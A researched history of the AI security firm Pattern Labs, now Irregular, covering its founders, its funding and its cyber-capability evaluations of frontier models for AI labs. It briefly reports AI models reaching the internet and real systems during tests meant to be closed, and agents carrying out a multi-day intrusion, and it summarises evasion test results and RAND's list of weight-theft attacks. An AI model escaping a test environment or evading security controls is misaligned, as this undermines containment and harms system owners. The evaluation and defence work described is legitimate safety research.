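# The founding of Pattern Labs, the AI security firm now called Irregular

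## The founders' careers before 2023

Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, is a Tel Aviv company that tests how well the most advanced AI models can carry out cyberattacks and develops defences against such attacks. Dan Lahav, the chief executive, and Omer Nevo, the chief technology officer, founded it in 2023. It worked largely out of public view until September 2025, when it emerged under its new name. By then it had raised $80 million, and its customers included OpenAI and Anthropic (CTech, *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*). A year later it was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion (Globes, *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation*, 2026). It had also made news for investigating cases in which AI models got onto the internet during tests that were supposed to be closed (Globes, *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*,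 2026).

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and frontier labs are the companies that build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone who copies them has the model. A cyber evaluation tests, in an isolated environment, how well a model can carry out tasks used in hacking. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a model for the company that built it. A system card is the report a lab publishes with a model, describing the model's safety tests and their results.

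Most of what is known about the two founders before 2023 comes from the founders themselves, who spoke to Ynetnews for *Meet the gatekeepers of AI* and to CTech for *We’re aiming to build the next Palo Alto Networks or CrowdStrike* (2026), when the company was already a success. Parts of their account can be checked against a scientific paper, old tournament results and news coverage of a company sale, which correct it in places.

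### Dan Lahav

Lahav is the son of a lawyer and of an executive in international industrial companies. He traces his interest in AI to a book of Isaac Asimov's stories that his father gave him when he was six or seven, and he told Ynetnews that he decided to learn English to read Asimov in the original. He told CTech that at 14 he was spending his summer holidays working in technology, and Google later paid $20 million for one of the startups he had worked at. CTech's 2025 article names a startup that fits this description, LabPixies. Neither article gives his job there or the years. *Partnering with Irregular*, a post by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's main investors, also includes the detail that he was working at 14, presumably based on Lahav's own account.

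Lahav did his military service in Unit 81, a technology unit of Israeli military intelligence, and went on to a master's degree in bioinformatics. Tel Aviv University's *July 2021* (2021), a short notice of congratulation, lists him as an MSc fellow attached to one lab in medicine and one in computer science. He must have worked at IBM before or during the master's, although the usual account, given by Ynetnews, is that he joined after his studies. His best-known IBM paper came out in March 2021, and the university still counted him as a student that July.

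He was an AI researcher at IBM and, according to CTech, received the company's Outstanding Technical Achievement Award. By his own account, he went there because of debating. He thought logical argument was one of the most important things people do and wanted to see whether a machine could take part in it, which IBM had a project to explore.

### Project Debater

IBM began Project Debater in 2012 to pit a machine against a champion human debater on stage. The project dates from the last years before large language models came to dominate AI. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes it in full in *Nature*, which featured the project on its cover. Lahav is one of the paper's 53 authors, so his claim to a *Nature* cover is sound.

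The debates followed a shortened version of the student format. After hearing the motion, each side had 15 minutes to prepare, then gave an opening speech and a second speech of up to four minutes each, followed by a two-minute summary. To handle this format, the IBM team divided the task among four modules.

The first, argument mining, supplies most of the content. Well before any debate, the system splits about 400 million newspaper articles into sentences and indexes each sentence by its words, the people and places it mentions, and the Wikipedia concepts it refers to. Once it receives a motion, it uses tailored queries to find sentences likely to contain a claim or evidence. Neural networks then rank those sentences by how likely they are to be relevant arguments, and a further step classifies each as for or against the motion. The system also broadens the topic where that helps. For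 a motion on the American two-party system, for example, it may also search for arguments about multi-party systems. It also collects material for the other side to predict what the opponent may say.

A second module, the argument knowledge base, contains arguments that apply to many debates. For example, opponents of almost any ban can argue that it will create a black market. People wrote these general arguments or edited ones that a program had extracted, and grouped them by theme along with counter-arguments, quotations and analogies. A classifier picks the themes that suit a new motion.

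To prepare rebuttals, the system lists claims the opponent might make, taken from the first two modules and, where the topic matches, from an online collection of debate arguments. IBM's Watson software transcribes the opponent's speech, and other components check which of the expected claims the opponent made. The system answers each of those claims with a stored counter-argument or a piece of mined evidence against it. It therefore has no direct answer to an unexpected argument, unless the argument contains one of a few emotive words, such as "harmful", for which the team had prepared stock responses.

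The last module, debate construction, follows fixed rules. It drops near-duplicate arguments, groups the rest by meaning, finds a theme for each group and selects the groups and arguments to keep. It then fills a template paragraph by paragraph, and a speech synthesiser reads out the result.

To test Project Debater's opening speeches, the researchers collected up to nine speeches on each of 78 motions. Project Debater, a summarising program and a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, each wrote one whole speech. Four more were strings of arguments from various sources, some of them written or checked by people, and expert debaters gave the last two. Fifteen crowd workers read each speech without knowing its origin and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech. Project Debater scored higher than everything except the human experts, who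 beat it by a small but statistically significant margin.

In a second test, twenty crowd workers per motion read the system's opening speech, a human expert's speech against the motion and the system's next speech, then judged whether the first speaker was giving a decent performance. The average score was above the neutral 3 on 75 of the 78 motions and reached 4 on 50 (64%). "Decent" is a modest standard, and Slonim and colleagues acknowledge that the workers read the speeches rather than hearing them and that the only comparisons were with simple controls, such as a second speech written for a different motion.

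On another set of 36 motions, the system's weakest performances contained about half as many words as its best (793 against 1,496 on average across the three speeches), because it found too little relevant text or its strict filters removed too much. Other mistakes came from handling context poorly. For example, when it was asked to support wider use of artificial insemination, it used arguments about livestock.

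Lahav's contribution to the project is hard to determine. He is listed thirty-first, but the author list is alphabetical apart from the first two names and the last, so his position doesn't show how much he contributed. He also appears to have co-written two IBM papers on scoring the quality of arguments, which would put him near the part of the project that chose which arguments to make. For *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), IBM's researchers collected 6,300 arguments and gave each a quality score between 0 and 1. They also assembled 14,000 pairs in which annotators had marked the better argument, and kept 9,100 of them after cleaning. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019) covered 30,000 arguments and scored each one individually, partly because comparing every pair would have taken about 450 million comparisons. Annotators gave yes-or-no answers, and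 the researchers tested different ways of turning these into a score and trained a language model to predict it. The *Nature* evaluation later used human-written arguments from this collection as one of the rival speeches, on the 23 motions for which they were available.

The public debates made the project famous, though they are weaker evidence than the tests. At a first showing to journalists in San Francisco in June 2018, the machine faced two Israeli debating champions. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli debate champs beat computer, just barely* reports that in a debate with Noa Ovadia on subsidies for space exploration, the audience preferred her delivery but thought the machine had taught them more. It also reports that the machine then won the audience over in a debate with Dan Zafrir on telemedicine. The official debut came on 11 February 2019, when the machine argued for subsidising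 preschool against Harish Natarajan, a former European champion. Natarajan won, as Nature Asia also reports.

The winner was whoever won over more of the audience. Since 79% already favoured the subsidy before the debate, the machine could gain at most 21% of the audience, while Natarajan could gain up to 87%. IBM did have some say in the topic, however. The motion was not used in training, but the team picked it from the test set as one likely to give a meaningful debate, according to Slonim (2019), in *Project Debater*. Noam Slonim, who led the project, said in Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* that the system was still somewhat worse on average than expert debaters.

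In the *Nature* paper, Slonim and colleagues thought it "implausible" that a single neural network could do the whole job, so they built four modules. But large language models, successors to the GPT-2 that was a weak rival to their system, now write the opening, answer the opponent and sum up with one network and no hand-made store of arguments.

### Omer Nevo

Nevo went to the same Tel Aviv high school as Lahav, about five years ahead of him. He then spent 12 years in Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, which he entered without a degree, unlike most of the people around him. He told Ynetnews that he headed cyber sections there. Later he helped found Arazim, a programme that trains students in computer science and mathematics for intelligence work. According to CTech, he helped design its academic track and eventually completed it.

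Careers in military intelligence leave few public documents, so the length of his service and the posts he held are known only from his own account. There is better evidence for his unit, since the Israeli press was already describing him as an 8200 veteran in 2019, before there was an AI security company to promote. Sequoia Capital's statement that he "began his career as an elite mathematician" reads like an investor's compliment and is harder to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. It omits his army service, and he sounds more like a practitioner than a mathematician, since he joined his unit without a degree and rose to run cyber teams.

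After the army, Nevo wanted some distance from cyber and founded a startup, NeoWize, with Yoav Cafri and Ronen Ness, who had both served in the army's centre for encryption and information security. Nevo was its chief executive. NeoWize worked for online shops, which know almost nothing about new customers. According to *NeoWize*, a page by Y Combinator, the American startup programme that backed the company, deep learning usually tries to get the most out of existing data, while NeoWize combined neural networks with "adaptive input" to create more and better data, so that it could predict from the first visit what a shopper was looking for. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli start-up NeoWize acquired by cosmetics retailer Il Makiage* reports the company's claim that this could raise sales by 20 to 30 percent from the first day.

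NeoWize had raised only $1 million, which it said had been enough to reach a profit, according to Globes' *Cosmetics co Il Makiage buys Israeli data co NeoWize* (2019). Il Makiage, a cosmetics company based in New York, bought NeoWize in November 2019. (Ynetnews names the buyer as Oddity, Il Makiage's parent company.) Nevo stayed on to run research and development, Cafri became chief data scientist, and Ness had left a year and a half earlier.

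Nevo then moved to Google. He told Ynetnews that at this point he was looking for something "with a positive impact on the world", and he has also held roles in effective altruism organisations. He says he set up a wildfire research team at Google. *Real-time tracking of wildfire boundaries using satellite imagery* (Ben-Haim and Nevo, 2023), a post on Google's research blog, describes his best-documented work from the period, a system that applies machine learning to satellite images to draw the edge of a fire and show it to people nearby. The system redraws the edge every 10 to 15 minutes, so it needs satellites that stay fixed above one region, since those in low orbit pass over a given forest only a few times a day. Ben-Haim and Nevo report that the boundaries were more accurate than those of similar satellite products and better than Google's own earlier ones.

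Google made that comparison about its own product. A later Google post, *Wildfire boundary maps expand to new countries in Europe and Africa*, describes some of the company's checks on the model. Google compares the predicted boundaries with "fire scars", shapes worked out after firefighters have contained a fire, and uses separate AI models to confirm that a fire exists. The post also announces the maps' expansion to 15 more countries, from Portugal to Kenya. The 2023 post lists Nevo and his co-author only as software engineers at Google Research, which neither supports nor contradicts his account of having founded the team. It does show that he was at Google in February 2023, nine months before he and Lahav founded Pattern Labs.

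### The debating records

Nevo and Lahav met at debating events at Tel Aviv University. Nevo's debating partner was his brother Sella, who later wrote a RAND report with Lahav about protecting model weights. Lahav's partner was a fellow student, Ayal Hayut-man.

Accounts of what they won differ. CTech wrote in 2026 that each had separately won world championships. Ynetnews and CTech's earlier article call only Nevo a world champion, and credit Lahav with the highest individual ranking in the history of the event. Much of the confusion comes from the structure of the event, the World Universities Debating Championship. Four teams of two compete in each debate, and judges rank the teams and score each speaker. After nine rounds, teams and speakers are ranked in separate tables. The best teams go on to knockout debates for the main title, the Open. Teams that speak English as a second language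 (ESL) can reach the Open knockouts if they rank high enough, and otherwise compete for a separate ESL title.

Nevo and his brother won the world debating title in the English as a second language (ESL) category in Manila in 2012, half a year after a European title, Velmer reported at the time in *Israeli brothers win world debating championship*. Israel21c's *Israelis win world debating contest* confirms it. (Both articles say more than 3,000 teams competed, which must be a mistake, because Israel21c also gives the number of participants as about 1,400.) Monash University won the Open category that year. Calling Nevo a "world champion" is therefore fair if the category is named, but the newspapers of 2025 and 2026 leave it out. If Nevo enlisted at 18, as most Israelis do, he won the title midway through his service in Unit 8200.

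At the championship in Mexico City around New Year 2018, Lahav and Hayut-man ranked first after nine rounds, with 25 of a possible 27 points, three more than the next team, according to *WUDC 2018* (2018) in the German debating magazine Achte Minute. Lahav was also the top individual speaker, with 764 points, an average of 84.9 a round. Hayut-man was second with 763, and the third-placed speaker had 746. The pair did not reach the final. Achte Minute's *Harvard, Oxford and Comillas are the champions for 2018* (2018) lists Harvard as the Open champion and Oxford as the ESL champion.

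Lahav is not listed as an Open champion in any other year either. CTech's 2026 sentence would be correct if he had won an ESL title at another championship, but the 2025 articles would probably have mentioned such a title, and they credit him only with the ranking. Most likely, somebody changed "best speaker at the world championship" to "world champion". The 2018 results show that he was the top speaker that year, one point ahead of his own partner, but they don't settle whether anyone has ever ranked higher. That would require comparing scores across decades, and judges' marking habits may have changed over that time.

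Lahav told CTech that he had to argue Iran's side in a world competition on whether it should stop funding its proxies in the Middle East, and the seventh motion in Mexico City matches his account. Nevo judged the ESL final there alongside Harish Natarajan, who debated IBM's machine thirteen months later. The autumn before Mexico City, Lahav and Hayut-man had won the Cambridge University tournament, where, according to Achte Minute, Lahav tied for first place among the speakers with an average of 83.6. By 2021 he had won more than 100 debating awards, according to Tel Aviv University, and that July he became the first Israeli student to serve as professional director of the world championship, which was held online that year.

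## The founding in 2023 and the first funding

### From Google to Pattern Labs

At the start of 2023 Nevo was still at Google and liked his job. According to Ynetnews, Lahav then came to him with an idea about AI in cyberattacks, a field in which very few people understood both AI and defence. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were focused on making their models more powerful. Lahav thought they would need a partner that did the same kind of research on security and could tell before a model's release whether it was safe.

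In 2026 the founders gave CTech a slightly different version, in which each had decided on his own that AI was near a turning point and the plan for a company came out of their conversations. The two versions are compatible if Lahav approached Nevo first and Nevo was already half convinced. The founders are the only witnesses, and they were recalling events from two or three years earlier. In Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026), Nevo says they started from the premise that AI systems would soon be powerful and autonomous, and felt that the world was paying far too little attention.

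Ynetnews dates the founding to November 2023, while CTech gives only the year. The company's trademark filing suggests an earlier start. Trademarkdir's *PATTERN LABS*, a copy of the US record, gives 5 July 2023 as the first use of the name in commerce. US law counts a service business's name as in use only once the business is providing the service, so the filing implies that Pattern Labs had a client of some kind four months before November. However, the applicant supplies this date, and the trademark office doesn't normally check it. The application, from June 2024, may also have been written carelessly, since it describes the company's services broadly enough to include consulting on telecommunications and genetic science. Perhaps Lahav began consulting under the name in the summer, and the founders count from November because both were committed by then.

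Incorporation dates might settle the matter, but neither the trademark record nor the press coverage includes them. Pattern Labs Tech Inc., a Delaware corporation, owns the US trademark. A second company, Pattern Tech Ltd, is number 516854460 in the Israeli register and has its seat in Tel Aviv. Effort's *A Single Firm is Behind OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta Hacking Scandals* (2026), an article hostile to the company, identifies both. The Delaware corporation kept its old name after the company became Irregular. UK IPO's *Trade Mark Journal No.2025/044* (2025), published on 31 October, several weeks after the change, lists it as Pattern Labs Tech Inc.

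### The RAND report

Around the same time, Lahav was helping to write *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how to prevent the theft of frontier models. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, published an interim version in 2023 and the full report the following year (RAND, 2024). The lead author is Sella Nevo, Omer's brother. He directs RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats and emerging technologies. His co-authors are Lahav, Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott, Yogev Bar-On and Henry Bradley. RAND lists Lahav's affiliation as Pattern Labs and everyone else's as RAND.

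Lahav was also the second author of the interim version. VentureBeat described him only as an "AI researcher" in its article on that version, *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. By the time SecurityWeek interviewed him and Sella Nevo about the full report, he was co-founder and chief executive of Pattern Labs.

The paper focuses on weights because a thief who has them can skip nearly all the work of building a model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Weights are also easier to guard than a model's design, because copying terabytes of data is conspicuous, whereas an engineer can memorize the design.

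The team interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in information security. The rest included government security specialists and experts on insider threats. If Lahav took part in the interviews, he was meeting the people his new company hoped to sell to.

From these interviews and published sources, the team drew up a list of 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. An attack made the list if there was evidence that somebody had carried it out in the real world, if several experts vouched for cases that weren't public, or if most of those who commented thought it new but likely. Many of the attacks are ordinary, such as guessing passwords or exploiting software that nobody has updated. Others involve bribing employees, placing a spy among job candidates, breaking in with weapons, or even a military takeover. Some are cheap, such as using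 a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

RAND's list includes distillation, in which an attacker puts huge numbers of ordinary questions to a model and trains a new model on the answers. Nevo told Ynetnews that he and his colleagues had worried about this since the day they founded the company, and that people laughed at them until the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model in January 2025. Ynetnews attributes that model's success to distillation from OpenAI. Lahav had put his name to RAND's warning the year before. The reaction described in the report was milder than laughter, with most of the experts agreeing that the feasibility of attacks specific to AI was very uncertain. Ynetnews goes too far in calling the company the first to identify the problem, since researchers had been using smaller models' answers to copy them for years.

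RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to five classes of attacker. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack whoever is easiest to reach. SL3 should stop organised cybercriminals and insiders. SL4 should stop most routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies, and SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the best of those agencies.

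To assign defences to levels, the team asked experts to score how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack against an average technology company, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). It then placed each defence in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it guards against. For example, eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for at least one of the two strongest. A company aiming for SL3 can therefore skip defences designed only for those eight, while a company aiming for SL5 needs all of them.

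The scores are rough because most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and the team looked for a "center of mass" of opinion instead of calculating an average. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones, so the estimates for the top two levels are the least reliable.

For SL5, which covers the strongest attackers, one measure RAND suggests is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the weights take up one terabyte and the only line out carries 100 kilobytes a second, copying them would take nearly four months, which gives the defenders time to notice. The same line could still carry more than 20 long written answers a second, enough for a research group but far too little for a popular chatbot.

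A second measure is special hardware that runs the model and returns its answers but never releases the weights, much as banks use sealed devices that can apply a secret key without revealing it. RAND also suggests training and research on completely isolated networks. Even these precautions leave gaps, because the list of attacks includes ways to reach isolated networks and to read signals that equipment leaks. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that developing the necessary defences might take about five years.

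RAND recommended eight near-term measures and thought a company could put most of them in place within about a year. They include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, letting fewer people access the weights, and running a programme against insider threats. RAND also advised AI companies to hire outside experts to attack their systems as a real adversary would. The hardest of the eight measures was confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it. Lahav, a co-author of the report, had a commercial interest in some of this advice because Pattern Labs stood to gain from it. The company's trademark application covers computer security consultancy, and by September 2025 it was using a form of confidential computing in its work for labs, according to CTech. RAND disclosed Lahav's affiliation, and an outside reviewer checked the report.

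AI companies and researchers have since used the levels as a common scale. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, refers to them when recommending how closely to guard the weights of models with such capabilities. A later RAND study on protecting the algorithmic insights behind AI models cites the 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular's own page on the report lists Lahav as a co-author.

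### The 2024 grant

The first outside funding on record was a grant from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that became Coefficient Giving in 2025. *Pattern Labs*, an entry in its public database, lists a grant of $6.8 million over two years, recommended in February 2024, to develop "software and analysis" to reduce the security risks of advanced and emerging technologies. The entry doesn't mention AI, but Open Philanthropy filed it under its work on global catastrophic risks.

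Most later accounts leave the grant out. CTech's 2026 profile puts the company's funding at $80 million and lists only venture funds and private investors. Ynetnews also begins with the two rounds of 2025. Globes reported in September 2026 that the founders had raised the $80 million "to found" the lab, which can't be right, because Pattern Labs had existed for almost two years when it announced that money. The grant may be missing because business reporters usually count money that buys shares, which a grant doesn't. But the omission hides the fact that the company's first large backer was a funder motivated by concern about catastrophic risks, which supported it more than a year and a half before it announced any venture capital.

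The grant was worth $3.4 million a year, a substantial budget for a new company with two founders. It may help explain how Pattern Labs could afford to offer AI labs free work, as the founders say they did.

Effort, however, calls Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Irregular's "first investor". Good Ventures pays for most of what Open Philanthropy recommends, so Effort is probably referring to the same $6.8 million. Pattern Labs most likely received that money as a grant, because Open Philanthropy calls it one and mentions no shares, and it has generally used the word "investment" when it took equity in a company. Good Ventures could have bought shares separately, but Effort gives no amount or date for such a purchase.

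### The staff

Little is known about the people who joined the founders in the first two years. The press profiles name only Lahav and Nevo, and Lahav's co-authors on the full report all worked for RAND. CTech counted 25 employees in September 2025, most of them in Israel, and 40 in spring 2026. Nevo told Globes in September 2026 that there were 50. That was twice as many as a year earlier, but the company was still much smaller than its customers.

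Lahav told Ynetnews that hundreds if not thousands of people applied in the two months after the company made its work public, and that the company had to rebuild its hiring process to handle fifty times the usual volume. He said the people he hires must offer AI companies something those companies can't achieve with their own staff.

### Links to effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Moskovitz is its largest donor, and many of its members regard advanced AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. Effort published its article on 14 September 2026, after several AI companies had disclosed that models had reached real systems during Irregular's tests. Effort calls Irregular an "Effective Altruist firm" and argues that the company's ties to the movement help explain how Irregular and Anthropic responded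 to the incidents.

Some of the links can be confirmed from the November 2020 launch post of the careers charity Probably Good, which names Omer and Sella Nevo as the charity's founders and Omer as a co-founder of Effective Altruism Israel. Other claims rest on Effort's reporting.

| Effort's claim | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| Omer and Sella Nevo founded Probably Good | The charity's own launch post confirms it |
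| Omer Nevo is on the boards of Effective Altruism Israel, Probably Good and Heron, another non-profit | The launch post confirms that he co-founded the first two, but doesn't mention Heron or his board seats |
| The brothers also founded a charity called Impact Focused Education | None beyond Effort |
| Lahav received $395,000, along with Sella Nevo, to start a course | None beyond Effort |
| Moskovitz's philanthropy funds Probably Good | Probably Good announced an Open Philanthropy grant, and EA Forum's *Probably Good* puts the total at $300,000 by July 2022 |
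| It also funds Effective Altruism Israel and Heron | None beyond Effort, whose own diagram shows funding for Heron but not for Effective Altruism Israel |
| Good Ventures was Irregular's first investor | Open Philanthropy recorded a grant of $6.8 million |

Effort describes the $395,000 as money for setting up a course rather than a personal payment to Lahav, and doesn't connect it to Pattern Labs.

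Effort then goes much further, describing Irregular as "inseparable" from the foundations that fund AI safety work and accusing it and Anthropic of using paid influencers to distract the public from their responsibility for the incidents. Shared donors and board seats can't establish that Irregular commissioned or directed the influencers, and Effort offers no evidence that it did. The venture capital Irregular raised in 2025 was also almost twelve times the size of the grant, so by the time of the incidents it depended far more on ordinary investors and paying customers than on the foundations.

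The case for concern about independence is stronger. Open Philanthropy funded Omer Nevo's charity before it funded his company. RAND thanks Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, among others, for helping with the editing, reviewing and strategic thinking behind the report that Lahav co-wrote. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, whose models Irregular tests. None of this shows that anyone influenced a test result or that Karnofsky had a part in the grant. But people rely on a third-party evaluator partly because it is separate from the company it evaluates, and a small group of people connects the funders, the evaluator and at least one of the labs.

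Effort also raises the concern that an Israeli firm may be beyond the reach of American oversight. This is reasonable for the staff and computers in Tel Aviv, but less so for the company as a whole, because one of its two legal entities is a Delaware corporation.

Irregular doesn't appear to have answered these claims publicly. Nevo has been open about his involvement in the movement, and signed the Probably Good announcement three years before Pattern Labs was founded. But the profiles of the founders in CTech and Ynetnews don't mention effective altruism or the grant.

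## The first work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

### From free help to paid research

The founders told CTech that they began working with the labs by asking their contacts which AI security problems they couldn't solve, then offering to work on them for free. Nevo told Ynetnews that for every problem, security managers hear from 20 companies that claim to have solved it, so he and Lahav looked for problems that managers didn't yet know how to define.

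Ynetnews adds that the founders had worked with the big American companies' development teams ten years earlier. That can only apply to individual researchers, since OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Lahav says the work began with writing memos alongside lab staff. Within weeks, he says, companies and governments had included it in their work plans, and he was brainstorming with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The founders are again the only source for the free work and for how quickly this happened.

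Paid research for the labs became the company's main source of income. In late 2025 Ynetnews put revenue at millions of dollars a year, mostly from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, with some from governments such as the UK and the European Union. The founders told CTech that they signed several seven-figure contracts in 2025, which made the company profitable "almost by accident". By then, many of the people they had first helped were senior enough to make decisions. The founders said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed its contract with them. They also turned their separate research projects into a product, Voyager, for simulating attacks and studying how models behave in them.

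### The published record

Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, is the earliest lab document known to name the firm. It appeared fifteen months after the founding date given by Ynetnews. Anthropic wrote that it had developed hacking challenges with "expert partners" and named Pattern Labs only in a reference at the end. Irregular has since confirmed it was the partner.

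Irregular's own list, *Publications*, includes no earlier evaluation for a named lab. It begins in May 2024 with a conference talk by Yoni Rozenshein about testing language models with hacking games. The talk's summary identifies governments and frontier labs as the groups interested in such tests, so the firm was thinking about both by then.

Google DeepMind followed in March 2025. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs. The paper thanks Lahav, Nevo, Ofir Ohad and Saar Tochner, all of Pattern Labs, for access to the firm's platform and library.

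OpenAI followed in April with the system card for its models o3 and o4-mini, in which OpenAI gave Pattern Labs a section of its own. (The web version of the card bears the date 1 March 2024, which is more than a year too early.)

Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), which covers later work, names Pattern Labs as its partner. Irregular's *A Frontier Fortnight* describes the company's part in the model releases of November 2025.

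| Date | Lab | Model or document | The firm's part | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Helped develop the hacking challenges | Anthropic |
| March 2025 | Google DeepMind | Paper on cyber evaluations | Supplied 50 challenges | Rodriguez and colleagues |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | Tested both models | OpenAI |
| June 2025 | Anthropic | White paper on protecting model weights and user data | Co-wrote it | Irregular |
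| July 2025 | Anthropic | Detailed results for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Tested both on 48 challenges | Anthropic, Irregular |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | Built network simulations | Irregular |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tested the model | Irregular |
| November 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Built network simulations | Irregular |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Developed the scoring system that Anthropic used | Irregular |

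These dates don't fit easily with what Nevo told Globes in September 2026. He said that over the past year "Google and OpenAI have become our clients", which sounds as if both had signed up recently. But in late 2025 Ynetnews counted both among the firm's main sources of revenue, and Rodriguez and colleagues were already calling Pattern Labs a "vendor" in March 2025. Nevo may have meant that the contracts had grown, or the translation may have blurred his meaning. The firm was certainly working with all three labs by April 2025. It is less clear when OpenAI and Google began to pay, though both were probably paying by the end of that year.

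Sequoia Capital's claim that the GPT-4 system card cites the firm is almost certainly a mistake. OpenAI published that card in March 2023, months before even the earliest date given for Pattern Labs' founding. The mistake probably comes from a September 2025 press release in which Irregular (2025) referred to "system cards for GPT-4 o3, o4 mini and GPT-5". No model called "GPT-4 o3" exists. Somebody at Sequoia probably read the name as two models and added a comma, in which case Irregular was referring to the o3 and o4-mini card. "GPT-4 o3" might instead be a garbled form of "GPT-4o", a 2024 model, but the company's list of publications includes no work on that model.

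### Testing o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI gave its outside testers early versions of o3 and o4-mini as well as the versions it planned to release. Pattern Labs tested the models on three skills. The first was evasion, or avoiding detection by security software. The second was network attack simulation, which meant exploring and attacking a simulated network with parts such as firewalls and file servers. The third was vulnerability discovery and exploitation, or finding a weakness in a program and writing code that takes advantage of it.

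Rodriguez and colleagues used challenges of the same three types. The challenges followed the capture-the-flag format of hacking competitions, in which the player has to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The researchers gave the model an attacker's goal, some details of the environment and a tool for running commands on a computer. In Google DeepMind's version, the model had 30 turns per challenge, with one command per turn, and succeeded if the flag appeared in a command, its output or the model's answer.

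| | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion, average success rate | 51% | 51% |
| Network attack simulation, average success rate | 29% | 25% |
| Vulnerability discovery and exploitation, average success rate | 29% | 34% |
| Easy challenges solved | 16 of 19 | 14 of 19 |
| Medium challenges solved | 7 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Hard challenges solved | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Each model solved 23 of the 36 challenges (64%), but neither averaged more than 51% on any skill, so the two figures must measure different things. Most likely, a challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of several attempts, while the averages covered every attempt. This difference matters for judging risk because an attacker who can retry freely needs only one success, but one who must stay unnoticed may get only one attempt.

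According to Irregular's post about the work, when given a target's source code, the models sometimes compiled it to make a copy they could practise on. But they also sometimes found information key to getting further into a system and then ignored it. OpenAI adds that they could mistake a small setback for a serious failure and change their whole strategy.

Pattern Labs concluded that o3 did better than its predecessor o3-mini but would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. OpenAI's safety group decided that neither model had reached the "High" level of cyber risk in the company's safety policy.

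The Gemini results from the month before were weaker, though the two sets can't be compared fairly because the challenges differed and the number of attempts may have too. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of its 50 challenges, including one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on tasks about staying hidden but only 6.25% on exploiting vulnerabilities, where it often fell back on generic strategies.

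These figures are now out of date. OpenAI has since retired o3 and o4-mini. In *Securing the AI Frontier*, a Sequoia Capital interview from late 2025, Lahav said that models could by then combine several vulnerabilities in one attack without human help, which the best models could not do a few months earlier. Around the same time, Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reported that some recent models had mostly mastered its older tests, even the hard ones, but that none had yet solved any of its new scenarios, which combine many tasks into a realistic attack.

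By 2026, models could chain such tasks into full operations, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*. It gave the example of a group of AI agents that had recently carried out an entire intrusion over several days, across several security boundaries. In April 2025, o3 had failed all four hard challenges in the company's evaluation, each a much smaller task.

### SOLVE

On 10 February 2025, Pattern Labs published SOLVE (Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities & Exploits), a system for scoring the difficulty of security challenges that it had already been using internally. According to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE*, the aim is to be able to say, for example, that a model reliably solves challenges at level 3, struggles at level 5 and fails at level 7. Often a challenge's authors judge its difficulty themselves, but labels such as "easy", "medium" and "hard" mean little unless different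 authors use them in the same way. The other standard method is to hold a competition and see how many people succeed or how quickly, which is expensive and makes it hard to compare challenges from different events.

SOLVE scores a whole challenge, including any hints and source code the player receives. It doesn't score a software flaw by itself, because the flaw's difficulty depends on what the attacker can see and wants to achieve. For example, it can score a challenge built around Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software, but not Heartbleed itself.

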